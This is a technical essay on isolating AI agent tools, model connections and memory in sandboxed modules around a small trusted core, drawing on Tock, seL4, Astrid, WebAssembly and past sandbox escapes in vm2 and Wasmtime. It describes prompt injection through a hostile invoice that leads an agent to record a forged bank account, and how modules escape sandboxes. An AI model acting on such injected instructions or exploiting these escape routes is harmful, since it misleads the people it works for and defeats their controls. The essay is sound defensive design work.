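# Capsule-style isolation of AI agents: sandboxed tools, models and memory on a small trusted core

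## What capsule-style isolation is and where it comes from

Capsule-style isolation is a way of building an AI agent from parts that do not have to trust one another. A small trusted core starts the parts, checks their requests and carries messages between them. Everything else (each tool, the connection to the language model, the agent's memory) is a module, a replaceable part that runs in its own sandbox, which keeps it from accessing anything except through the interface it was given. Each module comes with a manifest, a file in which its developer requests permissions for it. A permission is a right to perform one kind of operation on a stated set of resources, such as reading one mail folder.

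"Capsule" is not a standard term. Tock, an operating system for microcontrollers, used it in 2017 for confined components of its kernel. Astrid, an agent runtime from 2026, uses it for WebAssembly modules. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions the host supplies. The underlying security ideas are about four decades older than either system.

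### The agent loop and whose rights it uses

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program. The program sends the model a text containing the user's task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool or the program reaches a limit. Because the model only produces text, the program has to carry out any action the model requests.

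A hypothetical assistant handles a small firm's invoices. On a typical morning, its model calls the mail tool and gets back three messages, one with an attachment. It calls the parser on the attachment and receives an invoice number and an amount. It then checks its memory of suppliers for the account this supplier's bills usually go to, and calls the ledger tool to enter the invoice.

Usually, all of these tools are functions in one program, which the developer starts under an ordinary user account. They run in one process, so they share its memory, open files and passwords. A hastily chosen PDF library can therefore read the mailbox password and rewrite the ledger, though nobody decided that it should. Rights that code has merely because of the process it runs in are called ambient authority. Moving a tool into a separate program only partly solves the problem. An MCP server, a program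 that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, often runs under the same user account and can then open every file that the user can.

A model receives its instructions and its data in the same text and can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in the data that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an invoice the assistant reads could contain small print with an instruction to record a new bank account for the supplier. The developer can add a warning to the prompt, but the warning is also text, and the model may not follow it.

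### Least privilege, complete mediation and confinement

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One is least privilege: every program should have only the rights its job requires. A parser without network access cannot send an invoice anywhere, whether through malice or a bug, so anyone investigating a leak can rule it out. Another principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design small enough to inspect, which is why the trusted core should be small.

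Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. In an agent made of modules, the permission gate does this check. A module can affect the outside world only by calling a host function, which is a function of the trusted core, and the gate compares each such call with the module's permissions. A single route around the gate, such as a tool that can start arbitrary programs with the user's rights, makes the manifest worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised suspicion of any design that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A version of this problem appeared in Tock more than forty years later.

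Least privilege does not settle what a module may do with data it legitimately receives. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's service program, and asked how to stop the program from passing the data on. The program might write the data to a file that the program's owner reads later, hide it in a legitimate output such as the bill for the service, or leak it through a covert channel, which is something not designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine. He also saw that confinement has to be transitive, so if a confined program can call an untrusted program, that program must be confined too.

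The invoice parser is a service program in Lampson's sense. Denying it file and network access closes most of the routes he listed, but the fields it returns are still a legitimate output, and they pass to other modules.

### Tock's capsules

Tock runs on chips with tens of kilobytes of working memory and no virtual memory. *Multiprogramming a 64 kB Computer Safely and Efficiently* (Levy, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) describes its design for devices such as USB security keys and city sensor networks, where several independent programs share the hardware. On most embedded systems of the time, one faulty driver could corrupt everything else. Tock's developers wanted to accept drivers from hardware vendors and open-source contributors without letting those drivers corrupt the rest of the system, and they had almost no memory to use for isolation.

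Their solution depends on Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could reach memory without a valid reference to it. Research systems such as SPIN and Singularity had already used safe languages to confine kernel extensions, but Rust made this possible without the overhead of garbage collection. Rust's "unsafe" keyword permits operations the compiler cannot check, such as writing to an arbitrary address. Tock's core kernel may use unsafe code because it has to operate the hardware, but a setting in the capsules' source makes the compiler reject any capsule that uses it. A capsule can therefore reach only its own data and the references that the startup code gives it. As Levy and colleagues point out, a capsule with access to one device on a shared bus cannot use that access to reach another.

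A capsule runs inside the kernel's address space, in the processor's privileged mode and on the same stack as the core, and the two communicate through ordinary function calls. The compiler often merges them so thoroughly that the finished program has no visible boundary between them, which is why the isolation adds almost no overhead at run time. Hardware does not enforce this isolation, because the memory protection unit, a circuit that restricts access to ranges of addresses, is off while the kernel runs. Ayers, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Trust for Useful Embedded Systems Security*, which sets out Tock's threat model, therefore list compiler bugs, flaws in Rust and bugs in libraries or the core kernel as ways the isolation can be bypassed.

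Some capsules need more rights than the default. A maintenance console, for instance, has to stop and restart programs. Tock grants these extra rights through capabilities. In general, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Tock's *Module kernel::capabilities* explains that with the unsafe keyword alone, code can do either every dangerous thing or none. A function that stops processes therefore requires a capability as an argument. Only trusted code can create the capability, and the compiler rejects any capsule that calls the function without one. The board integrator, who assembles the kernel for a particular device, can see from the startup code which capsules hold extra rights.

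### Where Tock still relies on its capsules

The kernel never interrupts a capsule, but waits for it to finish and return control. This suits short driver operations and saves memory, but a capsule caught in an endless loop stops the whole device. Tock's documentation states that capsules can deny service to the kernel, whereas processes cannot. A capsule can also crash the kernel. In *Tock*, a retrospective on the project's first ten years, Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write that the design trusts capsules only for liveness, meaning that it relies on them not to hang or crash the system.

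However, many capsules serve several clients, for example by sharing one radio among all the programs on a device, and every client's data passes through them. Ayers and colleagues require such a capsule to keep its clients' data apart and to wipe a buffer before another client can see it. The type system does not enforce this, so confidentiality in these capsules also depends on manual code review. An agent's model connection and memory are in much the same position.

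Tock isolates applications more strictly. Levy and colleagues assume that an application's author may be unknown and hostile, so each application runs as an unprivileged process in a region of memory protected by hardware. It can be written in any language, and the kernel can interrupt it at any moment or replace it without rebuilding anything else. The memory the kernel needs to serve a process's requests comes from that process's own allotment, so an application that uses too much memory exhausts only its own supply. This isolation makes switching slower and limits the number of processes, with Tock's manual giving two to four as the typical maximum.

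The trusted core of the 2017 version had 3,554 lines of core kernel code, 6,824 lines for one chip's hardware and 295 for the processor. Its 21 untrusted capsules had 12,925 lines, just over half of the total. Ayers and colleagues report about 12,000 trusted lines out of 45,000, a much smaller share. Part of the difference is probably in how the code is classified. They put chip-specific code in the same middle tier as capsules, whereas Schuermann and colleagues class low-level chip support as privileged. Neither count includes the Rust compiler, which also belongs to the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold.

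### Faults that ten years of use brought to light

Tock now runs on tens of millions of devices, mostly in security chips. The developers of CHERIoT (2025), an embedded operating system that relies on special processor features for isolation, call Tock "the gold standard for security on non-CHERI embedded devices". Deployment on that scale shows that the design is practical, but it is weak evidence that the design resists attack. The faults researchers have published are more instructive on that point.

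One of them involved memory that an application shared with a capsule. The application could take back a shared buffer by offering a replacement. The core checked the buffer's bounds when it handed the buffer to the capsule, but after that it checked only that the application was still alive. It did not force the capsule to release the old buffer, so the capsule could keep using memory that the application had reclaimed. The core should have checked that the capsule still had permission each time it used the buffer, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. Version 2.0, released in 2021, keeps the buffers in the core and gives a capsule a temporary reference that it cannot store. This fix broke compatibility with every existing application and, according to Schuermann and colleagues, required a complete rewrite of the kernel's main loop.

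The core also had faults in how it handled applications. An application could share the same buffer twice, which gave a capsule two writable references to the same memory. The Rust compiler assumes that this never happens and optimises accordingly, so even safe code could misbehave. Checking for overlapping buffers would have been too slow on such small chips, so the developers instead changed the buffer's type to one for which the compiler doesn't make this assumption.

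In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) examined the core with a verifier, a tool that proves stated properties of a program, and found six bugs that broke process isolation. In one case, the code that hands control to an application did not lower the processor's privilege level, so the application could bypass the memory protection the kernel had just set up. In another, an application's memory could overlap with memory reserved for the kernel. They repaired the design by separating the layout of process memory from the hardware's alignment rules, then proved the isolation with about 3,500 lines of annotations on 22,000 lines of Rust. Because the core alone enforced the boundary, none of these bugs required a bad capsule to break isolation.

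Any outside library may contain unsafe code, so Tock's developers at first allowed only Rust's own core library in the kernel. They have since made an exception for certain well-maintained cryptography libraries. An agent builder can hardly be as strict, because running other people's packages is much of the reason for having modules.

### From kernel drivers to agent modules

Agent developers who borrow the word "capsule" mean something closer to a Tock process than to a Tock capsule. A Tock capsule is compiled into the kernel, and nobody can add one to a running device. Tock's design also assumes that the board integrator can read a capsule's source beforehand, though not that reading it will catch every bug. A user who installs an invoice parser from a public registry usually hasn't read its source. Astrid's documentation describes its capsules as "processes in the OS model", and its kernel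 loads them from separate files and routes messages between them.

WebAssembly falls between Tock's two mechanisms. Software confines a WebAssembly module, as it does a Tock capsule, but the host can load the module at run time and, with the right configuration, stop it if it fails to return. The name "capsule" does not guarantee any of these properties. An unrelated product called Capsule runs each agent task in its own WebAssembly sandbox, rather than each tool or memory store.

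Tock also has no counterpart to the language model. A reviewer can read a driver's source and form a fair idea of what it will do, but a model's next request depends on the text it has just been given, some of which strangers may have written.

### The invoice assistant in five modules

Applied to the invoice assistant, least privilege gives roughly the following division.

| Module | Job | What it needs | What it can do without |
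|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Fetches new messages and attachments | A connection to one mail server; a credential that can read one folder | Sending or deleting mail; the ledger; local files |
| Invoice parser | Turns an attachment into supplier, invoice number, date, amount and bank account | The bytes of one attachment; some memory and processor time | The network; files; credentials of any kind |
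| Ledger writer | Enters invoices | The right to add entries to one ledger and to look up invoice numbers, so that it can refuse duplicates | Changing or deleting entries; making payments; the mailbox |
| Model connection | Sends each turn's text to the model and returns the reply | A connection to one model provider; the key for that provider | Every other network address; direct access to mail, ledger or memory |
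| Supplier memory | Stores and finds facts about suppliers | Read and write access to its own store | The network; other files; the ledger |

The parser needs the fewest permissions, which helps because it is also the module most likely to run third-party code on a file from an unknown source. The model connection also has a short list of permissions, but nearly everything the assistant reads passes through it to an outside company. A permission list shows which resources a module can reach, but not how sensitive the data is that other modules send to it.

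No module can pay anybody. The assistant enters invoices and a person approves payments, so the worst direct harm to the ledger is a false entry. A false entry is still serious if that person tends to approve whatever is in the ledger.

### What the design has to withstand

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what must remain true regardless. For the assistant, threats can come from a malicious or buggy module, a manipulated model or a hostile document.

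The author of a malicious module controls all of its code and knows how the system works. Suppose someone publishes an invoice parser that does its job but also tries to collect mailbox passwords. In an agent built the usual way, it succeeds. In a sandbox without files or network access, it receives only the attachments that the core passes to it. It can still return a false bank account, and no permission check will catch this, because returning a bank account is its job. An escape is any effect that a module has beyond its permissions, whether through a broken sandbox, a faulty check or another module, so the false bank account does not count as one.

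A buggy module is harder to screen out than a malicious one because its author is honest, so checking the author's reputation doesn't help. A malformed attachment might exploit a memory error in the parser and take control of it, making the parser as dangerous as a malicious one. Bugs can also do real damage without an attacker, for example when a module that writes to a ledger misreads a decimal comma.

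An attacker who manipulates the model can influence what it requests. Prompt injection is the obvious cause, but a false record in the supplier memory or tampering at the model's provider would have the same effect. The trusted core cannot tell a manipulated request from a sound one by inspecting the model, so it has to treat every tool call as untrusted. Isolation limits which requests can succeed, but it does not ensure that the permitted requests are sound.

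Sending a hostile document is the easiest attack, because the attacker needs only the firm's mail address. The document may carry injected text for the model, malformed data for the parser or false information for the bookkeeper. An attack can also use several uncompromised modules in turn. For example, an invoice contains an instruction, the model follows it, and the ledger writer makes an entry that it is authorized to make. The ledger writer is then a confused deputy, a component that is made to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Security therefore depends as much on how such text passes between modules as on the strength of any single sandbox.

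This threat model assumes that the person who installs the assistant is honest and that no attacker has physical control of the machine. Its guarantees depend on the trusted computing base, which consists of the trusted core, the sandbox engine, the operating system and the hardware. Tock's history is a reason to expect bugs there as well. The design only partly protects against leaks through timing or processor load, including Lampson's covert channels. Tock's developers generally decline to defend against them because of the resources this would take. For the assistant, the risk depends on the module. The parser could signal only to something else on the same machine, while a malicious model connection could hide data in its ordinary traffic.

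## Deciding what the trusted core does

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) recounts how agent products gained the functions of an operating system one at a time between 2022 and 2026: a loop that carries out actions, access to files and programs, lasting memory and installable plugins. By 2026, coding agents had all of these and ran with the full privileges of the developer who started them. Anyone isolating such an agent therefore usually starts from one large program and has to decide which parts of it everything else must trust.

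### A test for each function

The builder first lists everything the agent does, in functions small enough to describe in one line. A function belongs in the core if a fault in it could break a guarantee about another module, such as the guarantee that the parser cannot access the network. All other functions move out into modules.

Operating-system designers have a similar rule. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in the processor's privileged mode and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article on the microkernel of that name, gives the principle behind this design: the kernel should do nothing an unprivileged process could do instead.

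For the invoice assistant, the test gives roughly this division.

| Function | What a fault could do | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Start modules in their sandboxes | Give the parser network access | Core |
| Compare host-function calls with permissions | Let the parser write to the ledger | Core |
| Carry messages and record who sent them | Pass off the parser's message as the mail reader's | Core |
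| Keep credentials and give each to one module | Give the mailbox password to the parser | Core |
| Limit memory and processor time | Let one module starve the others | Core |
| Record a person's approvals | Accept an approval that nobody gave | Core |
| Log what modules did | Hide a violation | Core writes the entries; a module stores and searches them |
| Install modules | Swap a module or widen its permissions | A module downloads the file; the core checks it and records the permissions |
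| Run the agent loop | Request the wrong tool call | Module |
| Parse attachments, look for duplicate invoices, match suppliers | Produce a false entry | Modules |
| Talk to the mail server and the model provider | Leak or falsify the data passing through | Modules |

The agent loop can run as a sixth module, the planner, even though it looks like the centre of the program. This works because the core already treats every tool call as untrusted, and a faulty loop can request only what a manipulated model could also request. Like the model connection, the planner still sees nearly everything the assistant reads.

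The search for duplicate invoices belongs outside the core because it protects the ledger from wrong entries, not modules from one another. A core that ran the search would also have to understand invoices.

The core has to produce the log entries, but storage and search can run outside it. Although a missing entry gives no module new rights, a module that wrote its own log could omit entries.

### Evidence for a small core

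Code in the core can bypass every check, so a bug there may break every guarantee. A smaller core should have fewer such bugs and take less time to audit. A fault outside the core should harm only what the faulty module could already reach.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tested this argument on Linux, whose kernel had about 26 million lines, all of them privileged. For each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017, they worked out what an attacker could have achieved if the same functions had run on a microkernel, with each service in its own process. The victim was a hypothetical bug-free application that needs networking, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers classified each vulnerability independently, assuming the worst effect its description allowed, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little information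 to classify.

| Effect on the application under a microkernel | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| It loses a service, but its data stays secret and intact | 19 | 17% |
| Some of its data could leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as before | 5 | 4% |

By this count, 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. One of the eliminated vulnerabilities was in a driver for wireless peripherals, where a crafted network packet could overwrite kernel memory. If the driver had run as a separate process, it would have had little more than the right to communicate with the Wi-Fi service.

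The 96% figure should be discounted somewhat. The microkernel system was hypothetical, and Heiser is one of seL4's developers. The study counts the Linux flaws that would be eliminated but not new ones that splitting the system into communicating processes might introduce. It also assumes an application that protects itself, for example by encrypting its files. This assumption matters a great deal for one file-system flaw. Biggs and colleagues argue in their text that the flaw would only make files unavailable to such an application, but their results table lists it as also exposing and altering data. The 29% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a verified kernel or a careful application. Biggs and colleagues estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

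These percentages do not apply directly to agents. The study covers attackers who exploit faulty code, but many attacks on an agent use permitted operations on false data, as when the ledger writer enters a forged bank account, and a small core does nothing to stop them.

Small size alone also does not produce isolation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four agents, including OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, and Nanobot, whose developers aim for a minimal code base. All four ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as their input processing. Nanobot may be easier to audit, but an attacker who uses a hostile message to take over its input-processing code already has the same privileges as the check.

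Performance used to be the main argument against microkernels, because every service request has to cross between processes. In the keynote *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) estimated this overhead for a busy server making 61,000 system calls a second. With two round trips per call, at about 1,000 processor cycles per round trip, it comes to about 4% of one 3 GHz core. This figure is calculated, not measured, and a WebAssembly boundary has different overhead. Still, the overhead is unlikely to be noticeable in an assistant that exchanges a few dozen messages per invoice and waits seconds for each model reply.

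### What a proof of the core covers

A small core can also make mathematical proof practical. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and was the first kernel whose developers proved that its implementation matches its specification. They also proved that the specification allows seL4 to enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. A further check shows that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

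According to Heiser, the first correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification would take about four times the work. Commercial microkernels such as QNX and INTEGRITY, which are small but unverified, have had critical vulnerabilities.

The seL4 proofs assume that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and that the hardware works as documented. As of March 2026, they applied only to a single processor core and could not rule out leaks through timing. They did not yet cover the version of seL4 that guarantees each task a share of processor time.

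They also don't show whether the permissions are sensible. If a designer mistakenly connects the parser to the network service, a verified kernel will provide that connection. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers. An agent builder who adopts it must supply these or take them from a system such as LionsOS, which builds them as separate modules.

### Code that moves out but keeps its authority

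The main objection to moving code out of the core is that it gains nothing if the code keeps its authority. Biggs and colleagues found a clear example among the five vulnerabilities that a microkernel would not have helped with. A phone's touchscreen driver had access to a shared hardware bus, through which an attacker could replace the phone's unsigned firmware and take control before the kernel started. Running the driver in a separate process would not have prevented this, because the driver would still have needed the bus. The 43 vulnerabilities that still threatened data are milder cases of the same problem, because a file server that holds an application's files can leak or alter them wherever it runs.

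Suppose the ledger writer runs in its own sandbox but logs in to the accounting system with the administrator's password. The sandbox protects the mailbox from the ledger writer, but it doesn't make the ledger any safer. Sandboxing a module that decides which requests to permit has the same limit. If the core enforces the module's decisions without checking them, the core's guarantees depend on the module, and the sandbox only limits what else the module can damage.

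The builder should therefore work out what each function moved out of the core could do with the rights it still holds, and then reduce those rights. For the touchscreen, this would mean a bus service that lets each driver access only its own device, much as Tock does. For the ledger, it would mean an account that can only add entries. If the accounting system can be accessed only with an administrator's password, a very small module can hold the password and accept only requests to add an entry. That module must still be trusted with the ledger, but it has far less code than a complete ledger writer and never handles attachments.

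The objection holds when the system is divided carelessly, and it explains why the core's line count is not very informative by itself. But it doesn't rule out the approach, because most of the assistant's functions can work with much less access than they would have in one shared process.

### Astrid's division

Astrid is a working agent runtime that applies this division. It changes quickly, so any description of it needs to specify a version. Version 0.5.1 dates from 24 March 2026, and 0.8.0 was the latest release on 19 June.

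The kernel of Astrid 0.5.1 contains no agent loop, no calls to language models and no tools. SourcePulse's *astrid*, an entry in a directory of software projects, lists model providers, orchestrators (planners, in the invoice example) and tools among the parts that run as swappable capsules. In Astrid 0.8.0, the command-line program is also separate and connects to the kernel's background process through a local socket. A user can kill the command-line program and reconnect without losing the session.

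Capsules communicate through a message bus in the kernel. A capsule publishes a message under a topic, and a dispatcher passes it to the capsules that registered for that topic. By default, each capsule gets four dispatch slots, so no single capsule can flood the bus. The dispatcher does not wait for a result, so a planner that needs to know whether the ledger writer made an entry has to wait for a separate reply.

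To load a capsule, the kernel reads its manifest, starts the engine listed there (a WebAssembly sandbox or an ordinary native process) and gives the capsule its own section of a shared database. From then on, the permission gate denies any sensitive host call not declared in the manifest.

Version 0.7.0 of Astrid identifies a capsule by the name in its own manifest and skips any later capsule with the same name. If two directories hold different capsules under one name, the one the loader finds first runs. Comparing the file's hash with that of the version the user approved would determine which one should run. To restart a capsule, the kernel removes it from the registry and loads it again from disk. If a task is still using the old copy, the kernel logs a warning and loads the new one anyway. Two copies of a ledger writer could therefore be active briefly, which is one more reason for it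 to refuse duplicate invoices.

### Loading and swapping by declared dependencies

In Astrid 0.8.0, each manifest also declares what the capsule provides and requires, using labels for tools, message topics, model services and outside connections. The loader orders the capsules with Kahn's algorithm, a standard method for sorting dependencies. It repeatedly appends a capsule whose requirements are all met by capsules already in the order. If the remaining capsules depend on one another in a cycle, the loader returns an error that names them.

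If a capsule has a requirement that no installed capsule meets, version 0.8.0 logs a warning, treats the requirement as met and loads the capsule anyway. For an ordinary tool, this is only a nuisance. If the parser is missing, for example, the planner starts but its first request to the parser fails.

A missing module is more serious when it performs a safety check. Suppose the firm adds a module that compares each bank account with the supplier's previous one, and the ledger writer declares that it requires this module. If an update removes the module, the ledger writer still loads and may enter invoices unchecked, depending on how its author handled a missing reply. A core should let a manifest mark such a requirement as essential, and should refuse to load the dependent module if the requirement isn't met. An operator running 0.8.0 can at least treat these warnings as errors at every start.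 Astrid is stricter about the file that assigns rights to groups of users, and version 0.7.0 refuses to start if that file is malformed.

Because the loader matches labels and not package names, a user can replace one model connection with another without changing the planner. According to Astrid's *Releases* page, users have been able to install two model providers side by side since version 0.5.1. Astrid calls these labels "capabilities", but a capability in the usual sense is unforgeable, while a label is only a claim that any capsule author can write. A replacement model connection receives the firm's mail as soon as the planner uses it, so the core should require approval for the swap as it would for a new module.

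### Astrid's audit log

Astrid signs every audit entry with the runtime's private key. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint of its contents, so changing an old entry breaks the chain and a verification run will reveal it. This protects the history from someone who can edit the database but does not have the key.

The core holds the signing key, so an attacker who controls the core can sign false entries. The chain also does not show whether someone has deleted its most recent entries, unless another machine has a copy of the latest hash. The invoice assistant could send that hash to a separate server every hour. Anyone investigating a suspicious entry in the ledger could then tell whether log entries more than an hour old had been deleted or changed.

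### Agent libOS and AgenticOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes another runtime that its author has built and tested. Its agents can load new skills, write their own tools and start child processes. Its central rule is that being able to see a tool does not give an agent the right to use it. Before each operation, the runtime checks that the process is alive, that it has a capability for the resource, that the task's limits allow the operation, that policy or a person has approved it, and that enough of the resource budget remains. The operation must also go through one of the runtime's own defined functions. All these conditions must hold, so a person's approval does not make up for a missing capability. A separate check covers where data may go.

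Agent libOS also puts crash recovery in the core. Before an action with an outside effect, the runtime records the planned action. If it crashes before the result comes back, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the action. This prevents a restart from making the invoice assistant enter the same invoice twice, although a person may have to check the ledger to see whether the invoice was entered.

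Zhang reports that all 33 test tasks succeeded safely, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials in 119 cases. All 12 workflow runs with real models were also safe and useful. These results show that the checks work in the situations Zhang thought to test. Even if the 119 cases had been independent random trials, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Zhang describes the real-model results as specific to the tested configuration, and does not claim to eliminate prompt injection or to provide a sandbox as strong as a kernel's.

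In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a design that they have not built or measured. Its minimal kernel only isolates memory, schedules processor time and certifies what is running. A policy layer above the kernel checks each request against the task declared in the manifest. A gateway holds the credentials and carries out approved actions. The agent's whole runtime is contained in an Agent Capsule, whereas a capsule in Astrid contains one replaceable part. The agent cannot open a file or a network connection directly, and can only request specific operations, such as fetching a structured document from a declared address.

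A build tool called Weaver would generate an interface for each agent that contains only the operations its manifest declares. An agent that declares no network access would have no network function to call. However, this makes the build tool part of the trusted computing base. Zhao and colleagues note that one undocumented function in the library Weaver draws on could open a back door. They also concede that the policy layer is more complex than the kernel beneath it, and suggest splitting it into isolated parts for network names, web requests, files, models and policy. The kernel's size is therefore a poor measure of how much code the design would have to trust. Agent libOS offers more evidence, but its core does much more than Astrid's kernel was meant to do.

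### Why the core grows

Astrid's kernel has also grown beyond the role its documentation still gives it, which is only to create the message bus, load capsules and pass bytes between them. In version 0.5.1, the kernel already held stores for permissions, approvals and user identities, as well as the audit log, a database and a virtual file system. Version 0.7.0 added separate file views, resource quotas and connection counts for each user, along with rights for groups of users. A later version has modules in the kernel for invitations and device pairing. By August 2026, its developers were describing Astrid as an operating system for "composable software" in general.

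Most of these additions pass the test for belonging in the core. A fault in the invitation code could admit a stranger as a user, and a fault in the quotas could let one user starve another of resources. The test keeps out code that doesn't need trust, but the core will still grow if the product needs more and more trusted functions. Because the invoice assistant serves one firm and perhaps two users, its builder can leave out invitations, pairing and groups, and should prefer a runtime that allows this.

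The core needs less code to enforce policy if it only looks up rules instead of interpreting them. A module can help a person write the rules in a convenient language and turn them into a plain table. The person approves the finished table, and the core then needs only enough code to find the matching row.

The trusted code for approvals is harder to reduce because a person decides based on what the screen shows. If a compromised module writes the question, it can describe a changed bank account as a spelling correction. The core should therefore build the question from the exact arguments of the request and apply the answer only to that request. The program that displays the question must also be trusted. When a user enables Agent libOS's graphical interface, Zhang counts all of it, including the outside packages it uses, as part of the trusted computing base.

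### Counting the trusted computing base

The size of Astrid's "kernel" package is a poor measure of how much code has to work correctly. A second package, the capsule runtime, contains the security gate, the dispatcher, the dependency sorting and the tracking of processor and memory use. Other packages provide the permission store, approvals, audit log and file system. All of this code is trusted, as are the outside libraries that run in the same process, such as the database.

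A useful count of what must be trusted starts from one guarantee and includes everything whose failure could break it. For the invoice assistant, every such count includes the trusted core, its libraries, the sandbox engine, the operating system and the hardware. It also includes the compiler, unless someone has checked the compiler's output, as seL4's developers have. Whether other items belong in the count depends on the guarantee.

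| Guarantee | What else must work correctly |
|---|---|
| The parser cannot access the network | The person who approved its manifest |
| Only the ledger writer can add entries | The accounting system's access control; everyone else who has a login |
| Mail text goes only to the chosen model provider | The mail reader, planner and model connection, which all handle the text |
| A person approved every new bank account | The approval screen; the code that identifies users; the person's attention |

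The operating system makes up most of the code that must be correct. A core of 10,000 lines running on a Linux kernel of 26 million lines is less than 0.05% of the total. A small core is still useful because a module in a WebAssembly sandbox cannot call Linux directly without first exploiting a flaw in the engine or a host function. A builder should therefore record both the amount of code that must be correct and the amount that a module can reach directly. The second figure includes the host functions available to the module, the code they call, and the parts of the engine that process its program.

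The notes for each release should include both figures. If either rises, the reviewer can ask which function or library caused the increase, and whether that code could run in a module instead. A library added to the core should get the same review as new code written for it, because both run with the same authority.

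## Choosing the sandbox for each module

A module's sandbox largely determines how much code the module can reach directly. An invoice parser running as an ordinary Linux process can make more than 300 kinds of request to the operating system. In a WebAssembly sandbox, the same parser can call only the few host functions that the core supplies. An agent's modules can use different sandboxes, so the builder can keep the strongest ones for modules that run untrusted code or open untrusted files.

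### Language-level checks and the failure of vm2

The lightest sandbox is the programming language. Tock isolates its capsules this way, using the Rust compiler to check them before they run. JavaScript has no such check, so a sandbox library has to intercept values at run time as they pass between the host program and the module.

vm2 was a widely used library of this type for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. It ran untrusted scripts in the host's own process and on the host's own engine, but gave each script separate global objects. Whenever a host object passed into a script, vm2 wrapped it in a proxy, a stand-in that checks every use of the object. A single unwrapped object could break the sandbox, because a script could follow its references back to the host's own functions.

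In 2022 and 2023, researchers kept finding routes in vm2 that lacked the wrapping, and the maintainer repaired each one. Some routes involved errors raised by host code, and others involved the callbacks that handle results arriving later. In July 2023 the maintainer discontinued vm2 and recommended isolated-vm, which gives each script its own instance of the JavaScript engine with separate memory. Development of vm2 later resumed, and in January 2026 it needed a fix for another critical escape, again through callbacks.

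vm2 had to check every way in which two programs on one runtime can exchange an object, and nobody had a complete list of them. A sandbox that shares no objects needs checks only on the functions that the host deliberately supplies. Language-level checks still suit code that the builder has written and wants to protect against mistakes. They depend on the compiler or interpreter and on every library in the process. By themselves, they don't stop a module from looping forever or using up memory.

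### How WebAssembly confines a module

Before a WebAssembly module runs, the engine validates it by checking that every instruction gets values of the right type and that every jump leads to a permitted place in the code. The engine then compiles the module to machine code and gives it a linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. The module's pointers are positions in this block. For each access, the compiled code adds the position to the block's starting address.

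A position could still lie beyond the end of the block. Fastly runs its customers' WebAssembly on its own servers, and its *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* explains how it prevents this without checking each access. A 32-bit position cannot exceed 4 GiB, so the engine sets aside more address space than that for every module and puts guard pages, which are addresses with no memory behind them, between the regions. The engine stops any module that touches a guard page. With 64-bit pointers, a position can be much larger, so the compiled code usually has to do a bounds check, which compares the position with the size of the block, before each access.

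WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so a module has to import a host function for either. If the core does not supply that function, the module fails to load, and the operator can see that it requires access it was not granted.

A PDF library compiled to WebAssembly still has its memory bugs. A malformed attachment can corrupt the parser's data and change what the parser returns, but it cannot reach the core's memory unless the engine or a host function is also faulty. The engine's compiler, its runtime library and the host functions are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

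In 2021, Cranelift, the compiler that translates WebAssembly into machine code, sometimes treated a large positive position in memory as a negative one. According to Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module*, this let a module reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory. Fastly's engineers noticed the fault because they were monitoring modules for unusual behaviour. They patched the compiler and recompiled every customer module, since the faulty machine code would otherwise have stayed in use. A core that stores compiled modules has to recompile them too after such a fix. Another critical flaw, recorded in the open-source vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023), also came from a wrongly computed address, on x86-64, the architecture of most servers.

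### The Wasmtime advisories of 9 April 2026

Wasmtime is a WebAssembly engine maintained by the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities. It compiles modules with Cranelift by default, but operators can choose Winch, a newer compiler. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, three times as many as the project published in all of 2025. The team found 11 of them in a three-week search with language-model tools, and a user found the twelfth in ordinary use.

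| Part of Wasmtime | What could happen | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch | Module accesses host memory | Critical, 9.0 |
| Cranelift on ARM64 | Module reads and writes host memory | Critical, 9.0 |
| Text conversion between modules | Read outside the permitted memory | Moderate, 6.9 |
| Text conversion between modules | Write outside the permitted memory, or a crash | Moderate, 6.1 |
| Winch | Wrong value returned when a table grows | Moderate, 6.1 |
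| Text conversion between modules | Host crashes on misaligned text | Moderate, 5.9 |
| Winch | Host crashes when a module fills a table | Moderate, 5.9 |
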